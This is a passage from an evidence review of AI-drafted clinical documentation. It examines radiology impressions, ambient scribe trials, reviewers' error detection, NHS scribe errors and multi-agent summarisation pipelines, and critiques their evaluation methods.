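Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, timed radiologists as they edited impressions. They trained T5, an open-source language model, on 282,525 reports from the University of California, San Francisco. Five chest radiologists then received 60 chest CT reports, 40 with an impression written by the model and 20 with the original impression. The radiologists could edit the impressions freely but did not see the scans.

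The radiologists spent an average of 18.29 seconds editing the model's impressions and 12.20 seconds editing the originals, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .13). They changed an average of 12.32 words in the model's impressions and 5.74 in the originals, which is unlikely to be due to chance (P = .003). Huang and colleagues cite this as a case in which a model's drafts increased the work.

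More importantly, nobody in the study wrote an impression from scratch. The study compared correcting the model's drafts with correcting finished text, which at these hospitals a resident had usually prepared and a senior radiologist had already revised. The model's drafts needed more correction than a specialist's text, but the study doesn't show whether using them takes longer than writing an impression, because it didn't time radiologists dictating their own.

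Specialists changed an average of nearly six words in the original impressions, even though another specialist had already approved them. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, but others were probably a matter of taste, and radiologists will make that kind of change to any draft, however accurate.

The extra time also depended on the case. For urgent findings, editing took about 11 seconds for both the model's impressions and the originals. For a mixed group that included lung nodules and chronic lung disease, editing took 23.55 seconds for the model's impressions and 9.24 seconds for the originals. These groups are small, and the model's impressions and the originals belonged to different patients, so differences between the patients may explain some of the differences in editing time.

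Huang and colleagues describe a 2026 study of brain MRI in which assistance from a model cut reading time by 13%, from 61 to 53 seconds, and the readers' diagnoses improved. Junior radiologists benefited more. The eight seconds saved are not directly comparable with the six extra seconds in the impression study, because the first figure covers reading a scan and the second covers editing a few lines of text.

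### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

The largest randomised trial to measure time studied visit notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to three groups. One group could use Microsoft's AI scribe, DAX Copilot, another could use a scribe from Nabla, and the third worked as usual. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025, and its main outcome was the change in the time physicians spent writing each note.

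| | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Change in writing time relative to usual care | −9.5% | −1.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | −17.2% to −1.8% | −9.4% to +5.9% |
| P | .02 | .66 |

The time saved per note is modest. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average for the Nabla group fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, also became 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds of the saving are attributable to Nabla. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have attributed all 41 seconds to the software. At 20 visits a day, 23 seconds per note adds up to just under eight minutes.

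The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which lowers the average saving. If the figures cover all of their notes and the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, Nabla saved roughly 78 seconds per recorded visit. A physician who used it in every visit might save less each time, since people probably choose the visits that suit the software.

The trial compared Nabla and DAX each with usual care, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely, so it also does not establish that Nabla is faster than DAX. The physicians reported similar performance from both.

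The evidence on accuracy came only from surveys, in which respondents on average reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns. There was one mild safety event. A shorter writing time could therefore mean either that the draft needed little work or that physicians had stopped reading it closely. Someone would have to check the signed notes against the recordings to find out which.

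A second randomised trial found a larger saving. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 27 sources, reports that 66 practitioners in that trial saved 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who leads AI work at UC San Diego Health, put the range across both trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day in a post that OncoDaily republished. He said some of these figures may be too high because they rely on usage data from Epic's software, and cautioned health systems against expecting scribes to pay for themselves through extra appointments.

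Observational studies have similar findings. Researchers at five institutions compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not and found modest time savings, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, gives a pooled effect on documentation time of −0.24 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from −1.10 to 0.61, so the result is compatible with either a large saving or a considerable increase in time.

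Averages also hide differences between clinicians and between visits. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one physician who used DAX Copilot reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". A third valued it for taking notes but said it could not produce a final note fit for closing the visit and billing. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology* reports that the same product saved time mainly in shorter visits at a children's cancer service. Notes on complicated patients probably contain more that nobody said aloud during the visit, which may explain why the tool saved less time in longer visits, even if longer notes leave more time to save.

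Human scribes are a useful comparison because physicians have to review their notes too. The emergency medicine review describes a programme at two hospitals in which human scribes cut physicians' documentation time by 36%. It also cites a study in which notes took physicians 4.3 minutes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Review can evidently be quick if the draft is good enough and the physician trusts whoever wrote it, but these figures do not show whether the quicker reviews were thorough.

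Scribes may make the work easier without making it much shorter. In the Los Angeles trial, the DAX group did not save a significant amount of time but rated its workload 39.9 points lower than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 400. The Nabla group's ratings were 31.7 points lower, which was just short of statistical significance. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham doubts that the small time savings in the five-institution study can fully explain the changes in burnout there. Correcting a text may be less tiring than composing one. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who had hoped for one but did not get it may have rated their workload higher as a result.

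### Few edits and no time saved

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface designed to make review fast. The software drafts reports that tell patients with a chronic disease how well they are keeping to their treatment. A small model, Qwen3-8B, writes each section from medication lists, device readings and a short dialogue with the patient. The physician sees the draft on a single page, with a chart beside the sentences it supports, then edits the text in place and approves it.

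Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports and rated them from 1 to 10 on twelve qualities, where 5 meant equal to the reports they usually write by hand. The average was 4.86, so they rated the drafts about as good as their own. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They had one minor safety concern and no serious ones.

Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79, which is not significantly different from 5. Writing such a report by hand typically takes them more than 15 minutes, so a draft that needs so few changes might be expected to save much of that time. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. The physician remains responsible for every sentence and so has to verify each one, however accurate the draft is.

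The explanation is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The researchers relied on the physicians' impressions of the time saved instead of timing them. One physician rated the time saved at 4.00, another at 5.00 and the third at 5.38, so the average depends heavily on who took part. The researchers asked twelve questions, but none about whether the physicians had checked every statement or why. Fourteen of the reports, more than half, were for patients the software had labelled urgent, and physicians may check routine reports less thoroughly.

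The amount of editing is a poor guide to how long review takes. A physician may spend five minutes confirming a dose and then change nothing, and software that records only edits would miss that time.

### When checking costs as much as writing

Reviewing a draft saves time only if reading it, verifying it against the source and editing it takes less time than finding the facts in the source and writing the report from scratch.

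A draft removes C. Whether it also removes F depends on how thoroughly the clinician verifies the draft. A clinician can find unsupported statements and inaccuracies by looking up each statement in the source, but finding omissions requires having read the source or remembering what it contains. In a full check of an unfamiliar record, V is therefore about as large as F, and the draft can save only the difference between the time needed to compose a text and the time needed to read and correct one.

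Consider the junior doctor who has to write the summary for the woman with pneumonia. With invented but realistic times, in minutes:

| | Writing alone | Draft with full check | Draft with check of its statements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through the record | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Composing the text | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading the draft | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Correcting the draft | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 15 | 9 |

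The full check saves three minutes. If the draft were poor and took six minutes to correct, the full check would save no time. The partial check halves the total time, but if the draft leaves out the repeat kidney test, the doctor will probably not notice, because nothing in the draft would prompt her to open the note that mentions it. The partial check would look better in studies that measure only time.

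Drafts save little time on short texts because these take little time to write. A specialist who has just dictated the findings of a scan can compose a forty-word impression quickly, and the Kyoto physicians wrote their letters in under three minutes. Clinicians still have to read the draft, and they spend more time editing it when they prefer different wording, even if every fact is right.

Visit notes are easier to check because the clinician can compare the draft with what they remember of the visit, so V is small, at least if the review happens soon afterward. The time saved is still limited, because the notes in the Los Angeles trial took only about four and a half minutes to begin with.

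A draft could save the most time after a long hospital stay, but a full check also takes longest then, particularly for a doctor who first met the patient that morning. The New York residents had ten minutes with the record before they started to edit, so even their three-minute reviews took thirteen minutes in total.

Better software can reduce V for some errors. Since the New York study, Epic's tool has added citations that link the facts in a draft to the notes they came from. A doctor can use them to confirm in seconds that the team stopped ramipril. She would still have to read the notes, or have something else search them, to discover that the kidney test is missing.

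## Which errors do reviewing clinicians miss?

Clinicians who review drafts correct many wrong doses, test orders and names, but they sign some reports with serious errors. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because the reviewer has to think of a fact that isn't on the page. A log of corrections can't show how many errors reviewers miss, because it records only the ones they catch.

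### Automation bias and other causes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes a conclusion from aviation research that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

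Doctors also overlook mistakes in their colleagues' writing, so an error that survives review isn't always a sign of automation bias. The New York residents, for example, left errors in drafts that they didn't know a model had written. Researchers could isolate automation bias by giving two groups the same faulty text and telling only one that a machine wrote it.

The invented patient with pneumonia illustrates the other causes. If the draft states that the doctors halved her ramipril when they in fact stopped it, the sentence is still fluent and medically plausible, so the junior doctor has no reason to question it. She met the patient only this morning and can't recognise the mistake from memory, as the doctor who stopped the drug would. The correct information is in one note among dozens. With other patients waiting, she will probably look up only the statements that seem odd.

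Errors that look odd are easier to catch. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, which may have helped those reviewers. Language models rarely write such sentences, so reviewers might catch a smaller share of the models' errors.

If the draft leaves out the repeat kidney test, the junior doctor might still think of it, because she knows doctors usually repeat the test before restarting ramipril. Medical knowledge would not help her notice an omission specific to this patient, such as a daughter's request that the family doctor phone her before changing any medicine.

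### Planted errors in chest CT drafts

In a planted-error experiment, researchers put known errors into drafts and then examine the reports that reviewers sign. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues did this in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), using 20 chest CT scans and three readers: one board-certified radiologist and two residents. GPT-4 created the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into a template. In half the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, such as inventing a finding or leaving one out.

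Each reader worked from these drafts for some scans and from a standard template describing a normal scan for the others. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

| | GPT-4 draft | Normal template |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 30 | 29 |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Median reporting time | 435 seconds | 573 seconds |

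The difference in errors could easily be chance. The difference in time is unlikely to be (P = .003).

The averages correspond to about eight errors in the reports that began as drafts and 11 in the others. They are not enough to calculate what share of the planted errors the readers caught. If about 15 of the 30 drafts had planted errors, there were between 15 and 45 planted errors in total, and if all eight remaining errors were planted, the readers caught between 47% and 82% of them. But some of the eight may have been the readers' own mistakes, and the reports may still have contained planted errors that the radiologist considered too minor to count.

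Faulty drafts did not clearly make the reports worse, which is mildly reassuring. However, the experiment compared them with a normal template rather than a blank page, and the template can also lead to errors. It describes every organ as healthy, so a reader who forgets to change the line about an abnormal organ leaves a false statement in the report.

The readers had the scan open and had to interpret it in both arrangements, whereas a doctor reviewing a discharge summary can sign it without opening the notes. Three readers are too few to represent radiologists in general. Acosta and three co-authors also work part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

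### Wrong suggestions in mammography

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides clearer evidence that a machine's suggestion can mislead an expert. Radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI program, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) includes the experiment in a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

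| Readers | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of their ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions may have helped readers, so the difference in accuracy after correct and wrong suggestions may overstate the harm from wrong ones.

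These percentages don't apply to text. A radiologist rating a mammogram makes a single judgement about an image that may be ambiguous, and the suggestion is a proposed answer to that same question. A clinician reviewing a discharge summary has to find the wrong statement among dozens, most of which are correct.

The record also shows whether many of those statements are true. For example, a reviewer who opens the right note will almost certainly judge correctly whether the doctors stopped the ramipril. The number of errors that survive review therefore depends largely on how often reviewers check the record, which the mammography experiment did not test. Reviewers could miss a larger or smaller share of errors in text than in mammography.

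Sánchez is also cautious about this kind of evidence, and uses "signal" in the review for findings from single studies or simulated reading experiments, which suggest a hypothesis but don't establish it. One such signal is that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer. This suggests that AI can mislead readers by omitting a finding as well as by suggesting a false one.

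### What clinicians change in scribe drafts

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two unnamed commercial ambient scribes with the final notes at the University of California, Irvine, from September 2024 to August 2025. Eight coders classified 713 edited passages in 200 notes by 73 clinicians, and could assign a passage to several categories.

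| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness and empathy | 3.1% |

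Clinicians correct facts as well as wording. One draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump", and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Others corrected the side of the body, or changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit.

Some edits made a diagnosis less certain, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians' replacements likewise added cautious wording more often than they removed it. A draft that states a suspected diagnosis as certain can mislead the next doctor even if every other fact is right.

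Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts contained errors or the edits were correct. A changed dose might correct the scribe's error or record a decision the clinician made after the visit. The sample included only notes with edits, so it can't show how many notes clinicians sign unchanged. It also can't show which errors they overlooked.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that, across 248 notes, doctors mostly added text to the drafts, with a median of 50 words added and none deleted. The drafts may have left out a lot but contained little that was false. Alternatively, the doctors may have added what they remembered about the patient and only skimmed the existing text. If so, they would be more likely to miss an unsupported statement than an omission, at least while they still remember the visit.

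Clinicians often respond to unreliable drafts by either editing them extensively or using the scribe only for the sections they trust, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Using the scribe for fewer sections leaves less text to check but makes it less useful.

### What a low edit rate can mean

A low edit rate can mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them closely. Suppose two clinics each review 1,000 drafts:

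| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 20 | 100 |
| Share of those errors corrected | 100% | 20% |
| Serious errors corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Serious errors left in signed notes | 0 | 80 |

The logs of the two clinics would show the same number of serious corrections, although one of them files 80 dangerous notes.

Personal style also affects the edit rate. Ear, nose and throat specialists in the Davis pilot found no problems in any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with editing data. Internal medicine physicians changed 9.5%, even though one of their drafts had the lowest quality score in the pilot. The samples are small, but they show that heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean a draft was wrong.

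Heavy editing doesn't necessarily improve a draft either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which a system called g-AMIE interviewed the patient and wrote the note. A physician then reviewed the note and often edited it, in many cases to shorten it. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. In the Kyoto trial, by contrast, editing raised the scores, perhaps because those raters also gave credit for language and conciseness.

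Clinicians differ greatly in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified one group (1.9%) with almost no changes to the drafts and another (13.5%) with very extensive changes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 41% of the 141 scribe users reported correcting nearly all of their generated documents and 16% reported correcting a tenth or fewer. Those who rarely made corrections may have had better drafts, simpler cases or lower standards.

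Editing time is only slightly more informative. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from May 2024 to June 2025 at 14 American emergency departments that used a scribe from the company Abridge. It compared each clinician's active editing time for notes written with and without the scribe. The median difference was about ten seconds (0.17 minutes), with a 95% interval from one minute less to about one and a half minutes more.

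For ordinary notes, the researchers counted editing time only after the clinician had a first version. Clinicians therefore spent about as long revising the scribe's text as revising their own, which is some evidence that they did not generally neglect to review it. But the researchers excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, which are the ones most likely to have had no review. They also excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, when a clinician might have been reading.

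If the 5.3% rate of potentially serious errors in the Davis figures also applied to the 14.9% of notes that physicians left unedited, about eight in every 1,000 notes would contain a potentially serious error that nobody had corrected. The true number would be lower if physicians mainly left good drafts unedited. This rough estimate excludes notes in which the physician changed something else but missed a potentially serious error.

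A change in how often clinicians edit drafts can reveal more than a single rate, but it has several possible explanations. Clinicians may edit less because the supplier has improved the scribe, because they have learned to speak in a way that suits it, or because they are paying less attention. Radiologists in Hong's later study approved more drafts without revision over time, and the reason is similarly uncertain. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs that physicians' vigilance has changed. A hospital that saw such a change would still need to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings to find the cause.

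### Errors that reached patients' records

Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, began looking into AI scribes after patients reported errors in their records. It collected 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Several patients had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One, who works in healthcare, found a false diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo.

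The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, describes four errors. The first appears to be the false diagnosis mentioned above.

| Correct information | AI-written text | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A test result of "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation of the nerves | Demyelination | Inaccuracy |
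| The drug the doctor prescribed | A drug with a similar name | Inaccuracy |
| The patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine | No mention of it | Omission |
| The doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed Prozac | The patient should continue taking Prozac | Unsupported statement |

The Next Web writes that no hallucinated fact misled anyone in these cases, but the instruction about Prozac fits the usual definition of a hallucination. All four errors could appear in a well-written document. The patients had an advantage over most reviewers because they knew which medicines they took and had been present for the conversation.

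These accounts can't show how common such errors are. People with a complaint are more likely to respond, and patients can report only the errors they notice. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do, and one respondent found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

Errors may be more likely to go unnoticed when a patient has a speech or communication difficulty. One such patient told Healthwatch that the notes did not match what they had meant to say. A clinician who had also misunderstood the patient would not notice the error. The British family doctors also reported difficulty with consultations involving several people (38% of users) and patients with complex histories (35%), among other situations.

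Software can also generate false notes for parts of a consultation it never recorded. Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (2026) relays a case in which the recording stopped halfway through a consultation and the AI scribe made up the rest. A clinician might recognise the false half if they reviewed the note immediately, but at the end of a long clinic they could confuse it with another patient's visit.

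In another case, the reviewer noticed the errors but they still reached the record. Fortune (2025) examined the NHS record of a patient whose summary, generated by Anima Health's tool Annie, listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with medicines and doses. He had none of these conditions. The summary also named a nonexistent "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

According to *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, on the blog rationals, the man had actually gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The false diabetes diagnosis led to an invitation to eye screening in the summer of 2025. An NHS representative said that a medical summariser, a member of staff who condenses incoming documents, had noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original version. Software that replaced the draft with the corrected version, instead of keeping both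 available to save, might have prevented this mistake, but more careful reading would not have.

### Aids to review

Source links, such as those in Epic's tool, let clinicians check individual statements quickly but don't reveal omissions. A sentence can also link to the right note but misstate it, and a hurried reader might take the link as proof that the sentence is accurate. Zhang's study of an interface with charts beside the text did not measure what share of errors the physicians caught.

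The software in Acosta's experiment highlighted any abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. This would draw attention to an invented nodule but not to a real one that the draft left out, because the line about the lungs would look normal. Every GPT-4 draft had highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether the highlighting improved the readers' accuracy.

Highlighting the statements a model is most uncertain about would let the reviewer check those first. This helps only if the highlights coincide with the errors, and an unhighlighted error might get even less attention when the passages around it are highlighted. Cautious wording can't replace highlighting, because "probable angina" expresses doubt about the diagnosis but doesn't tell the reader whether anyone mentioned angina.

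Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. General knowledge of how models fail is therefore not enough protection, although it may be better than none. Instead of a general instruction to review the draft, Guo and colleagues recommend that clinicians always check medication names and doses, tests and procedures, patient identifiers and the certainty of diagnoses. This routine could have caught the wrong drug name and the Prozac instruction in the NHS cases. It would be less likely to catch the missing migraine advice, unless the clinician also separately listed what the patient needs to do next.

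A hospital could measure its own reviewers by occasionally adding a known error to a draft and recording whether they correct it. Unlike an edit rate, this gives the share of errors that reviewers catch. The tests could also keep reviewers alert, and the measured share would then reflect how they work when they expect a test. A planted error could remain in a patient's record, especially if someone saves the wrong version, as in the Annie case. Using old or fictional cases avoids that danger, but clinicians may read more carefully when they know they are being tested and the patient isn't theirs.

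The Next Web reports that Healthwatch's findings point towards letting patients check their notes. Patients can recognise a false account of their own symptoms or medicines, and in the NHS cases some did. They are less likely to notice a misreported test result, because many would not know terms such as "null demyelination". Healthwatch polled 4,039 adults in April 2026, and 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking the text.

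## What do multi-agent pipelines add?

In tests by their own developers, multi-agent pipelines wrote more complete or more accurate reports than a single call to the same model. The separate roles may not be the cause, because the pipelines also used more computation and sometimes more information. Most of these tests compared reports that no clinician had reviewed, so they provide little evidence on whether a pipeline could replace a clinician's review.

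### How the common designs work

An agent in one of these pipelines is usually a language model with its own instructions, and several agents can share the same model.

In an extract-then-write design, one model call picks out the relevant facts from the record and another turns them into a report. Each call has a smaller job, but the writing call can't restore a fact that the extracting call left out. Asgari and colleagues also found that visit notes contained many more errors when a model listed the facts before writing than when it was given a direct instruction.

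MedAgentBrief alternates between extracting and writing because it adds to its draft from one progress note at a time. The typical patient in its first test had 12 progress notes. If every step takes one call, that patient requires 13 calls: one for a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note, 11 for additions from the remaining progress notes, and one for a final check.

The final check, for unsupported claims, is a simple case of writing, criticising and revising. Other pipelines repeat this cycle until the critic flags nothing new or they reach the maximum number of rounds.

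A third design has several readers and an adjudicator. In *MARCH*, a "resident" model trained on chest CT scans writes the first draft. Software then retrieves reports on other patients whose scans look similar or seem to show the same abnormalities. Three "fellow" agents, all GPT-4.1, each revise the draft using such reports. An "attending" agent, GPT-4o, merges their versions, and each fellow answers "agree" or "disagree" with a confidence from 1 to 3. The attending agent revises the report until it finds a consensus or reaches the round limit.

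In a hospital, the fellow and the attending radiologist would look at the scan themselves, but the instructions for MARCH's senior agents contain only text: the draft, other patients' reports and one another's comments.

### One error on its way through a pipeline

Suppose a pipeline like MedAgentBrief summarises the stay of the woman with pneumonia. Her admission note lists ramipril among her regular medicines. The note from day four records that the doctors stopped it. On days five and six, a busy doctor copied the medicine list from the admission note, so both notes still include ramipril.

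| Step | What the model reads | Possible effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Admission note and day six note | "She continues ramipril", because both notes list it |
| Addition from day four | Current summary and day four note | The model corrects the sentence, or overlooks the conflict |
| Addition from day five | Current summary and day five note | The outdated list may bring the error back |
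| Final check | Summary, perhaps with its sources | The false sentence stays, because a note supports it |
| Clinician review | Summary with links to the notes | The link leads to the outdated list |

Only the day four note contradicts the error, so the pipeline has one good opportunity to catch it. The final check protects against statements with no source, but this one has a source that is wrong. A clinician who follows the link to that source could become more confident in the false sentence.

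Several readers would help if at least one noticed the day four note and the adjudicator gave it more weight than the copied lists. A simple majority vote could keep the error. If the repeat kidney test were missing from the draft, none of these checks would necessarily restore it, since a search for unsupported claims only examines text already in the draft.

### Completeness

Grolleau and colleagues tested MedAgentBrief on 30 patients who stayed at Stanford for 2 to 14 days between January 2023 and June 2024. Senior physicians chose three key facts, such as a new diagnosis or a change in treatment, from each patient's original discharge summary. A jury of ten models then judged whether each new summary contained those facts.

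With GPT-4o, the pipeline raised the share of key facts in the summary from 48% with a single instruction to 65%, or about 15 more of the 90 facts. It also improved the score of every other model in the test, but it cost more and took longer.

The sample is small. Treating the 90 facts as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the gain of 3 to 31 percentage points. The facts are not independent, because three come from each patient and both methods summarised the same patients, so the interval is only a guide. The improvement was consistent across models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

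GPT-4o still left out about a third of the facts that physicians had singled out as essential. Only five of the 90 facts were follow-up actions, so the evaluation is also weak evidence on requests like the kidney test. Across all the systems, the jury found that between 10% and 25% of key facts were contradicted, fewer than were omitted.

*The anatomy of a personal health agent* compares an agent with its base model. Each wrote health summaries for 30 people from free text, laboratory results and data from wearable devices, and five clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which system had written them. The agent's summaries met the standard for comprehensiveness in 96.4% of ratings, compared with 64.2% for the base model. The clinicians rated 65% of the agent's summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of the base model's. However, they thought 15% of the agent's summaries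 could cause mild harm and 2% moderate to severe harm. Writing these summaries is also a different task from condensing a hospital stay.

### Removing false statements without restoring missing ones

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a pipeline that focuses on unsupported statements. One agent filters the source sentences, and a second drafts a summary from what remains. A third checks each draft sentence against the full source, and a fourth rewrites the sentences it flags. A supervising agent decides when to stop. The underlying model was Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

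On hospital notes, another Llama model rated the severity of unsupported content at 1.88 out of 5 for the pipeline and 2.11 for the single call. The pipeline scored higher on completeness (3.43 versus 3.25) but lower on coherence (3.88 versus 4.38).

Piya and Beheshti also asked 23 people to compare summaries before and after correction in three cases. Depending on the case, 78% to 91% correctly picked the original as having more unsupported content. Average severity ratings fell from about 4 to about 2. This shows that the pipeline can remove false statements, but the researchers used only drafts that contained some. At most eight of the raters had a medical or doctoral degree, and the researchers did not ask them about omissions.

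In one published example, the source describes a man with severe depression whose nausea the night before had led to suicidal thoughts and a plan to kill himself. He no longer had active suicidal thoughts but worried about future episodes. The first draft mentioned none of this. It included a history of car accidents and a doctor's name that were not in the source, and it called his physical examination normal.

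The pipeline removed the accidents and the name and corrected the examination, but it never added the suicidal thoughts or the plan, which the next clinician would most need to know about. Its own score for the summary's factual consistency still rose from 2.1 to 4.3.

This failure follows from the design. The checking agent examines only sentences in the draft, so it can't flag missing facts. The rewriting agent works from the filtered source, so it can't restore facts that the filter removed. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that their method leaves some omissions unaddressed.

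### Which parts of a pipeline help

An ablation study removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. *MARCH* includes one on 1,564 chest CT scans. The table's clinical score is the F1 score for 18 abnormalities. It combines precision (the share of reported abnormalities that are actually present) with recall (the share of abnormalities present that the report includes).

| Version | Clinical F1 | BLEU-1 |
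|---|---|---|
| Resident agent alone | 0.219 | 0.469 |
| One reviser, one round | 0.332 | 0.476 |
| Several revisers, one round | 0.352 | 0.475 |
| Several revisers, several rounds | 0.362 | 0.479 |
| Full system | 0.399 | 0.482 |

The first reviser accounts for more than 60% of the total gain in clinical F1. In a separate test on 100 scans, increasing the number of fellows from one to ten raised F1 only from 0.323 to 0.337, and 20 fellows did slightly worse than ten. BLEU-1, which measures word overlap, barely changed between versions, so an evaluation based on it would have missed most of the improvement.

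Much of the gain may come from the retrieved reports. The software finds them using the scan itself, including predictions for 18 abnormalities, so they bring in information that the first draft may have missed. The choice of language model made little difference, with F1 at 0.393 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and 0.391 for GPT-5. Testing the revisers without the retrieved reports would help separate the effects of revision and retrieval. The retrieval step and the clinical score both focus on 18 common abnormalities, so the system may score better than it would if a radiologist judged the whole report.

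Using other patients' reports can also introduce findings that the patient may not have. In a published example, the resident agent's draft described lungs without nodules. The fellows added a few tiny nodules after comparing the draft with reports on similar patients, and the nodules stayed in the final version. No agent looked at the scan again to check whether this patient had them.

The full MARCH system had a precision of 0.495 and a recall of 0.335, so about half of the abnormalities it reported were wrong, and it missed about two thirds of those in the reference reports. It still outperformed the best earlier system in the comparison, which had an F1 of 0.253. MARCH is therefore evidence that revision can improve a weak draft, but a radiologist would still need to check its reports.

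The ablation in AgenticSum is harder to explain. These are its scores on hospital notes, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 10.65 | 7.17 |
| With sentence filter | 11.30 | 5.61 |
| With filter and corrections | 11.42 | 7.85 |
| With supervising agent as well | 21.62 | 12.61 |

Almost all of the improvement appears when the researchers add the supervising agent, which never edits the text and can only change how many rounds of correction take place. Adding it nearly doubled ROUGE-L, which is surprising given that the corrections themselves had added 0.12 points.

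The filter also has a mathematical problem, because its published formula gives every sentence the same score. The formula uses attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each token when processing another. It adds up all the weights in the sentence and divides the sum by H × T, where H is the number of attention heads and T the number of tokens. But in each head, the weights for each token add up to 1, so the sum is always H × T and the score is always 1. Unless the software calculates something different, the filter can't separate important sentences from unimportant ones.

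### Pipelines that grade their own work

Some reported gains arise partly because a pipeline revises its output to score well on its own test. In *Agentic LLM Workflows for Generating Patient-Friendly Medical Reports*, Sudarshan, Shih and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to turn 16 radiology reports into letters for patients. The pipeline wrote several versions of each letter, scored them for readability and for how well their diagnosis codes matched the original report, and used the scores to improve the letters.

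The final letters matched 94.94% of the codes, compared with 68.23% for a single instruction. However, the pipeline optimized for this percentage, and GPT-4o generated the codes for both the original reports and the letters. If GPT-4o misread a report, the letter could repeat the mistake and still match.

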